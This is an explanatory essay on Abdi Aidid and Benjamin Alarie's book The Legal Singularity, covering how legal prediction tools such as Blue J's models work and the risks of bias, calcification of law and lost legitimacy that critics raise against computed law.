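# Abdi Aidid on governing legal AI: bias, legitimacy and democratic control

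## What the book proposes and how legal prediction works

The legal singularity is a proposed future state in which technology has removed practically all uncertainty about what the law requires. Benjamin Alarie, a tax law professor at the University of Toronto, introduced the term in 2016. He and Abdi Aidid, who teaches in the same faculty, developed the idea in *The Legal Singularity: How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, which University of Toronto Press published in July 2023. The book relies on legal prediction, which here means using a computer model trained on past cases to estimate how a court would decide a new set of facts. Aidid and Alarie expect such models to become so cheap and so good that people will know their legal position before they act, and they think this will make the law fairer. They also acknowledge that a model can learn bias from old decisions,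 that law may stop changing, that courts may lose legitimacy and judges may lose discretion, and that a few companies may come to control the tools.

The name borrows from the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which technical change escapes human control. In a 2023 interview with 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, Aidid limited the legal version to law and the institutions around it, rather than the transformation of society as a whole.

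### The authors and Blue J

Aidid was a commercial litigator in New York, where he says he spent much of his time running keyword searches for the right cases. In 2018 he joined Blue J, a Toronto legal technology company. As its vice president of legal research, he led the lawyers and analysts whose work went into its prediction tools. He now teaches torts and civil procedure, and the website for his book with Alarie, *The Legal Singularity*, lists him as Canada Research Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice. Alarie founded Blue J in 2015 with two other Toronto law professors, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon, and is its chief executive.

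Both authors have worked for Blue J, which sells the kind of tool the book recommends, and one of them runs it. Aidid kept a role there after he became a full-time professor. Harrison's *Book Review*, a notice for Canadian law librarians, lists him as Blue J's Legal Innovation Strategist. The company also promoted the book, and its blog series *The Legal Singularity* described the firm as "working towards the actualization of the legal singularity". Most of the published accuracy figures for these tools come from Blue J, so these ties matter for the evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

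### From uncertain law to complete law

The book's argument starts from the complaint that law is uncertain and that finding out what it requires is expensive, which few lawyers would dispute. In the interview, Alarie gives the example of a business owner who has read the US tax code and thinks a certain structure is allowed, but is not sure. Asking the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would invite scrutiny, so the owner goes ahead and worries until the years in question are too old to audit. People with smaller disputes and no money for a lawyer mostly give up.

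The book's next claim is that uncertainty favours the powerful. According to Markou (2026), whose *Engineered Autopoiesis* is a long critique of the book, its reasoning is that strong parties can exploit unclear law, so outcomes come to depend on wealth more than on merit. *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem* offers some independent support from employment law. It argues that vague tests of who counts as an employee, combined with workers' weak bargaining power and difficulty enforcing their rights, let employers set a worker's status in practice, leaving the worker to start a legal fight to change it.

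The proposed remedy is prediction. Alarie told the interviewers that the cost of predicting a legal outcome will all but vanish because computing power keeps growing and getting cheaper, more legal material is in digital form, and algorithms are improving. Most of those trends concern computing, but a model also needs judgments to learn from, and courts do not keep doubling their output of those. Blue J's *Economic Substance*, an article on one heavily litigated tax doctrine that discusses cases up to 2018, counted just over 60 decisions since 2011.

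The book calls the end point of this development functional completeness, a condition in which "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution" (p. 8, quoted in Alschner (2023), *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers*). Complete here means without gaps rather than finished, a distinction the book makes in a heading of its fourth chapter. The book also predicts that the law will become far more complex in its detail but easier for people to know, which could happen if software looks up the law for them.

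Prediction alone cannot satisfy the word "just" in that definition, because even a perfect prediction of what an unfair court would do is still a prediction of an unfair result.

### Legal statements as predictions

Aidid argues that law has always consisted of predictions. He is responding to lawyers who dislike machine prediction and tend to think of it as foreign to law. He draws on Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897, before he joined the US Supreme Court, that he meant nothing grander by "the law" than "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact."

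On Aidid's account, a person who says "I own this house" is predicting that a court would uphold the claim if someone contested it, rather than just reporting that a name appears on a document. Most ordinary legal statements are predictions of this kind. Clients usually want predictions too, rather than explanations of doctrine. They ask whether a court or a regulator will object if they arrange a deal in a certain way, and a lawyer answers from experience. A model would make the same kind of prediction using more cases than any lawyer could remember.

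The theory fits the client's situation much better than the judge's, because a judge deciding a case does not learn the right answer from a prediction of her own ruling.

### How a prediction tool works

Whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor is a good example of a question for legal prediction, because the answer affects taxes and unemployment insurance and the test is vague. In the United States, an employer withholds tax from employees' wages and also pays its own share. Contractors pay a self-employment tax of 15.3 per cent and have no employer-funded unemployment insurance. The IRS uses a list of 20 factors, which cover control over the work, control over the money and the type of relationship. No rule fixes how much each factor counts.

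The builders first collect past cases. Alarie and Gardhouse (2021) describe a Blue J model that draws on 361 federal tax decisions from 1927 to 2021. Courts found the workers to be employees in 183 of them and contractors in 178. Legal researchers then read each judgment and code its facts as answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether the hirer set the schedule and whether the worker had to file regular reports. They also record who won. Griffin and Alarie (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code*, explain that Blue J gave this job to people because the language models of the time could not infer what a judgment left unstated as well as trained tax lawyers could.

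In the next step, training, an algorithm searches the coded cases for the patterns of facts that go with each outcome. The algorithm, rather than a person, calculates from those outcomes how much a fact such as control over working hours should count, and the weight of one fact can change with the others present. The builders leave some cases out of training and then check how often the model predicts them correctly, which is a fairer test than using cases it was trained on. A user then answers the same questions about a new worker, and the model returns an outcome with a probability.

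Alarie and Gardhouse used the model to predict whether Uber drivers were employees or contractors. Under the contract in force before 2020, it gave a 69 per cent probability that a driver who worked full time and only for Uber was an employee. If the driver worked part time and also for a competitor, it gave a 60 per cent probability that he was a contractor. Under Uber's looser 2020 contract, the part-time driver's probability of being a contractor rose to 83 per cent. But when the researchers added the minimum pay, expenses and health benefits required by a new California law, the model predicted that he was an employee, with a probability of 65 per cent. In an earlier article, Alarie tested the model on a decided case about a radio host who had found his own sponsors. It gave a 95 per cent probability that he was a contractor for that work, and the court had also found that he was. When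 Alarie changed three facts, the model gave a 68 per cent probability that the host was an employee.

The Uber column recommends such models to companies that hire workers, for litigation strategy and "more effective lobbying" as well as for classifying workers correctly. A company that can see which contract term would change the predicted classification can redraft that term. If only the company has the tool, prediction adds to the advantage that, under the book's proposal, it should remove.

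### What an accuracy of 90 per cent means

The book's main evidence that prediction works comes from the economic substance doctrine, a US tax rule that lets courts refuse a tax benefit when a transaction follows the letter of the tax code but changes nothing except the tax bill. Alarie gives the example of a taxpayer who leased printing materials for stamps, supposedly worth over $280,000, earned $14 in revenue over two years and claimed nearly $50,000 in losses and credits. According to Markou, the book reports that the authors' own models are more than 90 per cent accurate on this doctrine.

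Blue J's columns from the same period give more detail on the sample and the method. *Chemoil* (Yan and Alarie 2022) describes a model trained on 250 cases, each reduced to 25 facts and circumstances. Griffin and Alarie report that every US tax model the company had released agreed with the courts at least 90 per cent of the time, and 94.7 per cent on average.

Alarie and Gardhouse report 97 per cent accuracy for the worker model, but they measured it over the entire database, including the cases the model had learned from, which inflates any model's score. Researchers working with the Conflict Analytics Lab reached 91.5 per cent on the same kind of question in *Determining Worker Type from Legal Text Data Using Machine Learning*, so good results are not unique to Blue J.

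How good an accuracy rate is also depends on how evenly the outcomes are split. Rulings for employee and contractor status were about equally common, so always answering "employee" would be right 50.7 per cent of the time, and anything above 90 per cent is impressive. Another of Blue J's topics is attempts to have one person's service income taxed in the hands of someone else. Griffin and Alarie note that these succeed in only 5.8 per cent of rulings, so always answering "no" would be right 94.2 per cent of the time. How good 90 per cent is for economic substance depends on how often the government wins those cases.

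If 1,000 taxpayers each ask the model whether a planned transaction would survive in court, and it is right 90 per cent of the time, 100 of them get the wrong answer. At the average accuracy of 94.7 per cent, 53 do. Some go ahead with a deal that fails, lose the tax benefit and face a penalty of 20 to 40 per cent. Others abandon a lawful deal. We can't tell from the accuracy rate how many fall into each group. The estimates also depend on the 1,000 resembling people whose disputes went to judgment, and most taxpayers' disputes never do.

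A harder problem is that the model needs the facts before it can make a prediction. Chemoil, a fuel company, was suing for more than $6 million in tax credits on mixtures of ethanol and gasoline. On the government's version of events, Yan and Alarie's model gave the company a 17 per cent chance of showing economic substance. The chance rose to 49 per cent if the court accepted that adding gasoline served a real purpose, to 76 per cent if it also counted the credits as profit, and to 82 per cent if it found that the company had traded at market prices. Whether to count the credits was itself a hotly disputed legal question, but the model took the answer as an input. It could show how much the answer changed the company's chances, which would be useful to a litigator, but it left the legal question open.

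### Probability and certainty

Alschner, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who admires much of the book, criticizes this gap between what the tools produce and what the legal singularity promises. He distinguishes "soft" predictability, a best guess at what a court will do, which lawyers already sell, from "hard" predictability, which is certainty. The book's goal is hard predictability, but machine-learning models produce probabilities, so they can only provide more of the soft kind. Alschner adds that the authors concede, late in the book, that a model may lack some of the legally relevant information.

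Blue J's own work supports his point. *Economic Substance Doctrine Still Giving Perrigo Heartburn*, a Blue J column on a pending case, reports that the model predicted a win for the taxpayer with 68 per cent confidence, and warns that the issue "could go either way". If such percentages are reliable, the prediction will be wrong for about 320 of every 1,000 taxpayers who receive it. The percentage is still better than no number, because it shows taxpayers that their case is doubtful.

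Software can give definite answers if programmers write a law out as logical rules, an approach known as rules-as-code. Alschner is surprised that the book devotes so little space to it. But much of the law is too messy to write down that way, which is why the authors prefer models that learn from cases.

In the University of Toronto's article *The Legal Singularity*, Alarie softens the promise by calling the legal singularity an ongoing process of improvement, not a final destination. That is easier to defend, but it gives up much of what "complete" seemed to mean. His article on economic substance describes a more ambitious route, in which a vague standard evolves into a series of rules for each situation. That could produce certainty, but only if a legislature, court or tax authority decided to treat the predicted answer as binding, and a model's accuracy doesn't give anyone the authority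 to do that.

Alschner also complains that a book published in 2023 has so little on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which he thinks may do more than anything before them to help ordinary people understand the law. Aidid and Alarie had begun writing about four years earlier, and they added an afterword on ChatGPT. The field has changed since then. Alarie's website, updated in 2026, describes Blue J as an AI tax research platform with more than 5,000 client organisations, and Markou finds that courts already use predictive analytics and that some decisions on eligibility for public programmes are already automated. The accuracy figures above are for the older, narrower models and do not carry over to a system that answers any question in prose.

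The book deals with risk in chapters 1, 5 and 9, according to the table of contents from the University of Toronto Press. Chapter 1 has a short section headed "Hazards Ahead", and chapter 5 responds to critics who think that computed law leaves out something essential or threatens the rule of law. Chapter 9, the last before the conclusion, covers ethics and divides the problems into those that begin in society and those that come from the technology.

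## Bias and outdated rules carried over from past decisions

A prediction model learns from old decisions, so it also learns any flaws in them. If lenders, police or courts treated a group unfairly, the model can carry that treatment into new cases. If a rule has gone out of date, people who rely on the model may keep applying it. The book's chapter on ethics discusses the first risk, and Aidid devoted a talk to the second two years before the book came out.

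### Social problems and technical problems

Chapter 9 separates problems that begin in society from those that come from the technology and the limits of the knowledge it can capture. It calls the first kind reflection and amplification problems, because a tool repeats or enlarges whatever is in its data, and the second kind techno-epistemic problems. Alschner finds the division useful, and gives racial bias in police arrests as an example of a social problem and the omission of crucial data from a model as a technical one. Aidid told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog that some people assume a machine's decision must be neutral, and that trade secret laws may stop a defendant from cross-examining an algorithm. He counts both as technical problems, but he thinks a lot of what people call AI bias is social.

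One of Aidid's examples is a tool that decides who qualifies for a mortgage insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency. For decades the FHA practised redlining, refusing to insure loans in Black neighbourhoods. In a 2023 episode of EY's podcast *Better Innovation*, he said a tool built on the agency's records would keep African Americans from being rated creditworthy. Another example is a model that predicts the right wage for an employee. If its builders ignored the history of unequal pay, it might set a woman's wage at 78 cents for every dollar it set for a man.

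Those two tools are imaginary, but courts already use risk scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. Aidid points out that their builders often relied on arrest data, criminal histories and earlier convictions, all of which reflect racism in the United States. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, that the scores predict recorded events such as a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed court date.

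Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 200 of every 1,000 people released by the courts commit another offence within a year. Police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 100 of the offenders there, compared with 50 in the second. A model trained on the arrest records will learn a risk of 10 per cent for the first neighbourhood and 5 per cent for the second. It predicts arrests correctly, but it makes people in the first neighbourhood look twice as dangerous as people in the second, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

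Leaving race out of the model doesn't solve this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the tools exclude race but typically include age, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones. A postcode can stand in for race in the same way.

Blue J's tools are built from court judgments, which have the same weakness. In the book, according to Markou, Aidid and Alarie answer critics who defend traditional legal reasoning by citing studies of misclassification in US federal courts, which they say show predictable injustices, particularly to women and people of colour. The worker-classification model learned from those courts' decisions. If the studies are right, a model that agrees with the courts more than 90 per cent of the time will agree with many of the unjust rulings too.

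### Fixing the source or adjusting the tool

Aidid concludes that society has to fix these problems at their source. He told EY that technology is "at best holding up a mirror", and that if engineers try to tinker their way out of a social problem, "at best we're masking it". According to Alschner, the book also argues that nobody should redefine a social problem as a technical one and treat it by manipulating the input data. More hopefully, Aidid also concludes that a biased output can expose an injustice that is otherwise spread thinly across thousands of workplaces. He thinks people who tolerate the pay gap in that form would be shocked by a machine that openly priced women at 78 cents.

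The worry about masking is reasonable. A lender could adjust its tool to approve Black and white applicants at equal rates and then announce that it had dealt with bias, even though many Black families would still have less wealth because of redlining. But a mirror is a poor comparison for a tool that makes decisions, because its decisions can also cause amplification, the other half of the book's own term. When the mortgage tool refuses a family, the family goes without a house and never builds the repayment record that might have changed the next prediction.

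Ending unequal policing or closing the wealth gap could take generations, but inflated risk scores are harming defendants at bail hearings now. Engineers can help these defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two methods, which are removing correlations with race or sex from the data before training and adding a fairness constraint to the algorithm's objective during training. They also note that tools that treat female offenders like male ones may overestimate how likely the women are to reoffend, so taking sex into account could make the scores both fairer and more accurate. That adjustment would correct a mistake without masking the underlying causes of bias or stopping anyone from working on them.

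Aidid comes closest to an answer in the EY interview, where he agrees that the fixes are not easy. He says that anyone who builds tools in areas with an ugly history must pay attention to it, and that nurses and other workers who know the field should help design them. This advice can help prevent badly chosen questions, but a well-designed questionnaire can still give a model accurate records of unfair treatment. He leaves open whether a court or lender should adjust such a tool, suspend it or keep using it while the source of the unfairness remains unfixed. Human review, which both authors want, would help people who know that something went wrong and can appeal.

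Exposure has a similar limit, because the injustice shows only after someone collects the outputs and compares them by group. The wage model is shocking because someone puts the two figures side by side. A woman who asks it about her own salary sees one number, and a rejected borrower sees only their own rejection.

Suspending the tools would not give people an unbiased decision either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of court data on US magistrate judges, found that small formulas could capture most of the judges' decisions, but that in some cases the judges differed substantially, so they treated similar defendants unequally. Whether to adjust a tool or drop it therefore depends on how it compares with the judges who would otherwise decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that such comparisons are hard to make and have given mixed results.

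### Calcification

Aidid uses the word "calcification" for the risk that relying on predictions from old cases will make future law repeat the past. In *Legal Prediction and Calcification Risk*, a talk at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics in October 2021, he asked whether fewer cases will depart from precedent, even when justice requires it, if lawyers and judges depend on such predictions to write their arguments and opinions. He was most concerned about areas where social values change faster than courts produce new precedents. According to its summary, the talk would also cover ways to reduce the risk, but the summary doesn't name them.

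Predictions can keep an outdated rule in place even if no judge looks at them. Suppose an outdated rule makes it hard for a group of workers to claim compensation, and claimants have won 10 of the last 100 cases. A model trained on those cases gives the next typical claimant a 10 per cent chance. Clients drop any claim with a predicted chance below 15 per cent because the legal costs aren't worth it. No judge then hears a case in which she could change the rule, and no new judgment enters the data. A year later the model still predicts 10 per cent, even if judges have changed their minds and half of the claims would now succeed.

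A real model would give claimants different chances of winning, and those with chances above 15 per cent would still sue. But they have the strongest claims under the old rule, so a court can find for them without changing it. Claims that need a new rule to succeed would no longer be brought.

Lawyers have always talked clients out of weak claims, but they disagree with each other, so a client whom one lawyer turns away may find another who is more hopeful or more stubborn. That variety shrinks if every lawyer consults the same model. Some litigants will sue anyway, such as campaign groups that want to change the rule and can afford to lose, so the feedback loop would seldom be as strong as in the example. It would be strongest for people with ordinary disputes and little money, whom the book is most concerned with helping.

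Aidid welcomes part of this filtering. He told EY that courts are clogged with cases that should have settled or never been brought, and that good predictions would let judges focus on the "tough, sticky situations". But a hopeless claim and a claim that ought to change the law can receive the same low score.

Maggen (2021), in *Predict and Suspect*, describes the same mechanism outside litigation. He imagines software that helps doctors and other professionals decide whether to report suspected child abuse. People disagree about how much physical punishment the law should accept, and their views change. Software trained on past classifications would flag only what counted as abuse in the past, so newer kinds of case would not reach the officials and courts that could reconsider the definition. Maggen argues that a tool can stop the law from developing even when a human makes every final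 decision.

Judges' own use of software could add to the effect. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) argues that turning rules into algorithms gives them "a new kind of permanency", on top of the common law's existing preference for precedent. In a survey reported in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60 per cent of the US federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk scores, and that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. So far the evidence gives more reason to worry about cases that never reach court than about judges who simply follow the software.

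### The book's reply and the problem of new facts

The book's reply depends on its distinction between complete law and finished law. *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 4)*, Blue J's summary of the chapter that makes this distinction, adds that people will still have to advocate for legal change and argue about what a just outcome is. In the 3 Geeks interview, Aidid said people might depart from the outcome an algorithm predicts after considering changing social values or consequences that the data missed.

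Aidid's reply works for legislatures, which can repeal a bad rule without waiting for a lawsuit, but less well for courts. A judge can depart from a prediction only in a case that somebody brings, and in the compensation example nobody brings one. Aidid is right that people would remain free to change the law, but he doesn't explain here what would prompt them to do it.

Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou raise a deeper objection about what a model can learn at all. In *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (2020), they argue that law is a social institution, and that a computed version could copy the structure of legal reasoning but miss the political, economic and cultural pressures that make law evolve. Markou's 2026 article sets out their account of how law evolves. One part is correcting errors, as appeals and repeated lawsuits gradually remove bad decisions. They think machine learning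 can model this part, which they compare to backpropagation, the procedure that traces a neural network's mistakes back to the settings that caused them and adjusts those settings. The other part, which they call forward-propagation, is extending old categories to new facts. When a court applies an old word to a situation its drafters never imagined, it also changes what the word means, and so breaks from precedent while applying it. Deakin and Markou hold that machine learning cannot capture this.

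Blue J's work on Uber, described above, is a fair test of the claim. The model classified drivers under a type of contract that barely existed when courts decided most of its cases, which looks like extension to new facts. But it used a fixed set of questions drawn from older disputes. If those questions leave out something that matters about app-based work, such as control through customer ratings, the model can't account for it until a person adds a question.

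Alarie thinks software can learn to extend the law too. He told EY that one could build a model of how judges have filled gaps in the past, then use it to work out how an astute judge would fill a new one. Judges do have habits, so this may work for gaps that resemble earlier ones. It is weakest when judges begin to fill gaps differently because society has changed, which is the problem Deakin and Markou stress most.

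According to Markou, the book never fully answers this argument. Aidid and Alarie group Deakin and Markou with critics who believe that law has an essence no computer can capture, and reply that computational law uses the same building blocks as any legal reasoning, namely established rules and established facts. This reply doesn't address what happens when a new case changes the rule. But Aidid and Alarie do make a good moral objection to Deakin and Markou's description of legal reasoning as a kind of experimentation, which is that the experiment is carried out on litigants' "life, liberty or property". In the compensation example, 90 of 100 claimants paid for a lawsuit and lost. A tool that spares the next 90 from doing the same helps them, even if it also prevents the case that would have helped everyone after them.

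### One precedent against many data points

The computer scientist Reuben Binns, whom Markou quotes, points out that a single new precedent can overrule many old ones in case law, whereas in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally".

Suppose one worker in the compensation example sues anyway, and the highest court throws out the old rule. Most claimants should win from then on. But a model that only counts wins now has 11 in 101 cases, so its prediction rises from 10 to just 10.9 per cent. It would take six wins in a row to pass the 15 per cent at which clients stop dropping their claims, and 80 to reach an even chance. Real models weigh the facts of each case, but they also learn from all the decisions in their data, and Blue J's worker model drew on decisions going back to 1927. Builders can fix this by deleting the overruled cases or by coding whether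 each case came before or after the change. Either fix requires the ordinary legal work of noticing the new precedent and working out which old cases it affects.

Even a large language model that reads the new judgment can fail to identify which earlier cases it overruled. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 US Supreme Court decisions that had expressly overruled earlier ones. Each model received the full text of each decision and had to name the case or cases it had overruled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 71 per cent, while two of the smaller or less capable models scored below 3 per cent. An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case, so some of the wrong answers were partly right.

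The models also did worse on old judgments. GPT-5 was right in 82 per cent of the decisions since 1954 but only 35 per cent of those before 1882. When the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times out of 236. These models date from mid-2025 and current ones are much stronger, so a lawyer could probably get better results today. Even so, the models were given text containing the correct answer each time, and it is harder to discover that a precedent has been overruled without being given the judgment.

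### Language models as judges

Several experiments have compared language models with human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's portrayal did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model.

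Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study, says they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner reported a similar contrast. When deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. Posner thinks this is because the models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasons that judges publish, and have no access to whatever else influenced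 the judges. If he is right, a model trained on judicial opinions will follow precedent more closely than the judges who wrote them.

This is a warning about calcification, but the war crimes experiment doesn't show that human judges are better at updating the law. Posner and Saran see the judges' flexibility as a strength because it lets them avoid bad outcomes. But the judges were swayed by how likeable the defendant seemed, and a judge who goes easier on people she finds sympathetic may also be harder on people unlike herself. The freedom that lets a court abandon an outdated rule also allows the bias covered in the first half of chapter 9's framework.

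Language models are not always indifferent to such things either. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including versions of ChatGPT 5, Claude and Gemini, on short legal scenarios adapted from psychology experiments. The models showed less of the halo effect than people do, meaning that one attractive quality did less to improve their view of a person's other qualities. But they showed more of the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. Past decisions can also sway a model that looks them up while it works. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of earlier cases separately and found that the two pushed the model's decision in opposite directions. A biased record can therefore affect a new decision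 even if the model's training was unbiased.

Most human judges must also follow precedent strictly. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, told her co-author in Norton and Rapoport (2025), *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." But she might add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the appeals court to reconsider. A language model could also write that footnote if asked. The footnote can only change anything if the losing party appeals, and a client who has just read a prediction of 10 per cent may decide not to.

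## Whether computed law would be legitimate, and what would be left to human judgment

A judge who follows a rule she dislikes still has to sign the decision and explain it, so the losing side knows who decided and why, and can argue to a higher court that the explanation is wrong. This helps make law legitimate, meaning that people have good reason to accept it even when it goes against them. A system could predict every ruling correctly and still lack legitimacy if nobody had to answer for its decisions.

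Defenders of legal software reply that human judges are hard to understand too. Christine Remington, a Wisconsin assistant attorney general, said of a judge's head that "it's a black box, too". Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, quote her and answer that a judge must explain an important decision and can be questioned and rebuked for discriminating. Their answer doesn't depend on judges being candid, because a judge who hides her real motive still has to publish an argument that others can attack.

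### Rules for one driver and courts with fewer judges

According to Blue J's summary of chapter 4, Aidid and Alarie expect computers to make possible two kinds of law that would replace today's rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, is clear but doesn't suit every situation. A standard, such as a duty to merge "reasonably safely", is more flexible, but drivers learn exactly what it means only when a court decides afterwards. A dynamic rule would change with conditions, so a speed limit might fall when traffic is heavy. A microdirective would be an automatically produced instruction that tells one person what the law requires in one situation. Alschner reports that the book draws here on Anthony Casey and Blue J co-founder Anthony Niblett, and that its example is a speed limit based on a particular driver's experience.

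Suppose a legislature tells such a system to keep each driver's risk of a fatal crash below one in 10 million per trip. On a wet evening, an experienced driver's dashboard shows a limit of 100 kilometres an hour and a new driver's shows 80. Neither driver has to guess what the law requires, and the road may well be safer than with a single limit of 90. But people chose the figure of one in 10 million and decided how the system would estimate risk. If the system relies on age, a careful 19-year-old who has never had an accident must slow down because of how other 19-year-olds drive.

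The book describes a future court system as a "collaborative network populated by humans, humans with AI, and pure AI systems". Alschner reads this as a replacement for today's judiciary that would make millions of decisions, and notes that the authors also discuss connecting judges' brains to computers. Markou reads them more cautiously, as proposing that judges stay and routinely use predictions. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog reports that they would keep humans involved in courts and arbitration for a significant period. These accounts may describe different stages, but Alschner complains that the book gives few details of how people and machines would work together in the final stage. These details matter a great deal because letting software issue a parking fine, with an appeal to a judge, is very different from letting it evict a family with no appeal.

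### Reasons, interpretation and the charge of elitism

In EY's *Revolutionizing law with AI* (2024), Alarie recalls that his 2016 article on the legal singularity drew both anger and enthusiasm, and that the criticism led him and Aidid to write the book. They respond to that criticism in Chapter 5.

The law professor Frank Pasquale is one of the main critics. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), he imagines a red-light camera that fines a motorist and takes the money from her bank account, with no appeal. No official's prejudice affects the fine, but he argues that the camera has only shifted responsibility from officials to the people who wrote its code. A motorist who crossed the line to let an ambulance pass needs someone who has to listen to her. He therefore holds that a responsible person must give the reasons for a legal decision in words. He accepts some automation, such as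 a chatbot that issues fishing licences.

Pasquale and Cashwell show how a prediction can be correct without containing a reason. They examine a 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, whose model predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy. The model based its predictions on groups of words in the court's judgments, regardless of what the words meant. In cases under Article 8, which protects private and family life, the most predictive group included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". If the court used the model to choose which cases to hear first, it might put sons ahead of daughters, and no judge could defend that in a written decision. The accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would have scored 50 per cent and the model was given the facts as the court had summarised them in the same judgment it was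 predicting.

That model is ten years old, and a current language model can write a fluent explanation of any result. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, warns that text resembling legal reasoning is not evidence that legal reasoning produced it. But the warning is based on GPT-4 and earlier systems, and newer models reason far better, so critics would be unwise to rest their case on what machines can't do. Pasquale's argument holds up better because it is about responsibility. Nobody can discipline a model for a bad explanation or vote it out of office, however good its explanations usually are.

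Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels and Nijmegen, puts more weight on written language. A word like "reasonable" can be read in several ways, so people can contest how an official applies it to them. In a passage that Markou quotes, she argues that legal certainty thrives on "the need to interpret, the ability to contest" and the need to reach a decision. On this view, certainty means that a dispute will be heard and decided, even if nobody knows the result beforehand. A driver who takes a bleeding passenger to hospital at 95 can argue under a standard that her speed was reasonable, but a microdirective that sets the limit at 80 leaves her no word to interpret. The system's designers could include exceptions for emergencies, but only for the kinds they had thought of.

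Hildebrandt isn't against prediction as such. McBride quotes her as writing that "autonomy, accountability and justification all depend on prediction", because people need to anticipate how others will judge what they do. In *Introductory Address*, she also tells lawyers to come to terms with legal technologies, but asks whether the rule of law lends itself to computation at all.

In Markou's account, Aidid and Alarie reply that such critics defend complexity for its own sake and cast judges and lawyers as the elite who decipher the law, with everyone else in a minor role. They see elitism in Pasquale's description of lawyers as members of a shared vocation rather than providers of a service. They have a point, because the right to contest the meaning of "reasonable" does little for a driver who can't afford a lawyer, and a clear number on the dashboard would usually help her more. But their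 reply doesn't weaken Pasquale's demand for reasons, since people without lawyers have the most to gain from an explanation they can follow.

Their other reply, which they also give to Deakin and Markou, is that computed law is built from rules and facts, as a lawyer's reasoning is. But rules and facts are the inputs to a decision, and Pasquale and Hildebrandt are asking who interprets the rules and who can object. The reply is also doubtful for microdirectives, because an estimate that a 19-year-old is likely to crash is not an established fact about anything he has done.

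### The resemblance to legal formalism

The idea that rules and facts are enough resembles legal formalism, the view that law is a closed system that yields one right answer when a judge applies it correctly. The best-known formalist is Christopher Columbus Langdell, who ran Harvard Law School in the late nineteenth century. Functional completeness looks similar, because under it the law would have no gaps and would give a just answer to practically every question. It also has formalism's main difficulty, which is that a rule doesn't determine how it should be applied. A judge can't tell from a ban on vehicles in a park whether an electric scooter is a vehicle, and has to consider what the ban is for.

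The comparison is awkward for Aidid and Alarie because they rely on Holmes, a famous critic of formalism. Hildebrandt (2017), in *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, recalls Holmes's view that the life of the law is experience rather than merely logic. She adds that earlier legal AI emphasized logic, while machine learning depends on a kind of experience drawn from data. Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, sees the legal singularity as fulfilling legal realism, the movement that followed Holmes in studying what courts actually do.

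The comparisons to legal realism and formalism are both partly right. Computed law is realist in its method, because a model learns from what judges did, including when they departed from the rules, but its goal of a complete system with an answer to everything is formalist. A model can show how judges will probably treat scooters, but treating that prediction as the one right answer requires assuming that judges usually get it right.

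### Predictability as a check on power

Weber, a law professor at Georgia State University, assumes for the sake of argument that perfect legal prediction will become possible, and agrees that it would make the legal system more efficient. He imagines software so complex that people can get its answers only by running it, and calls the result "law on autopilot".

His objection depends on distinguishing two forms of predictability. Under the weak form, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, people can find out what the law requires and plan their lives. The strong form, which he traces to John Locke, also requires the government to exercise its power openly, so that people can understand its rules, demand reasons and refuse to accept arbitrary ones. Weber argues that enthusiasts for the legal singularity pursue the weak form and neglect the strong one.

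Suppose a government wants to keep people away from a protest in the capital. If it cut the posted limit on the motorway to 30, it would slow everybody down and cause an outcry. If it instead used microdirectives to cut the limit only for drivers its software rated as likely to attend, it would slow a few thousand people. Each would see a speed limit on the dashboard as usual and know exactly what the law required, but none could tell that the government was abusing the law.

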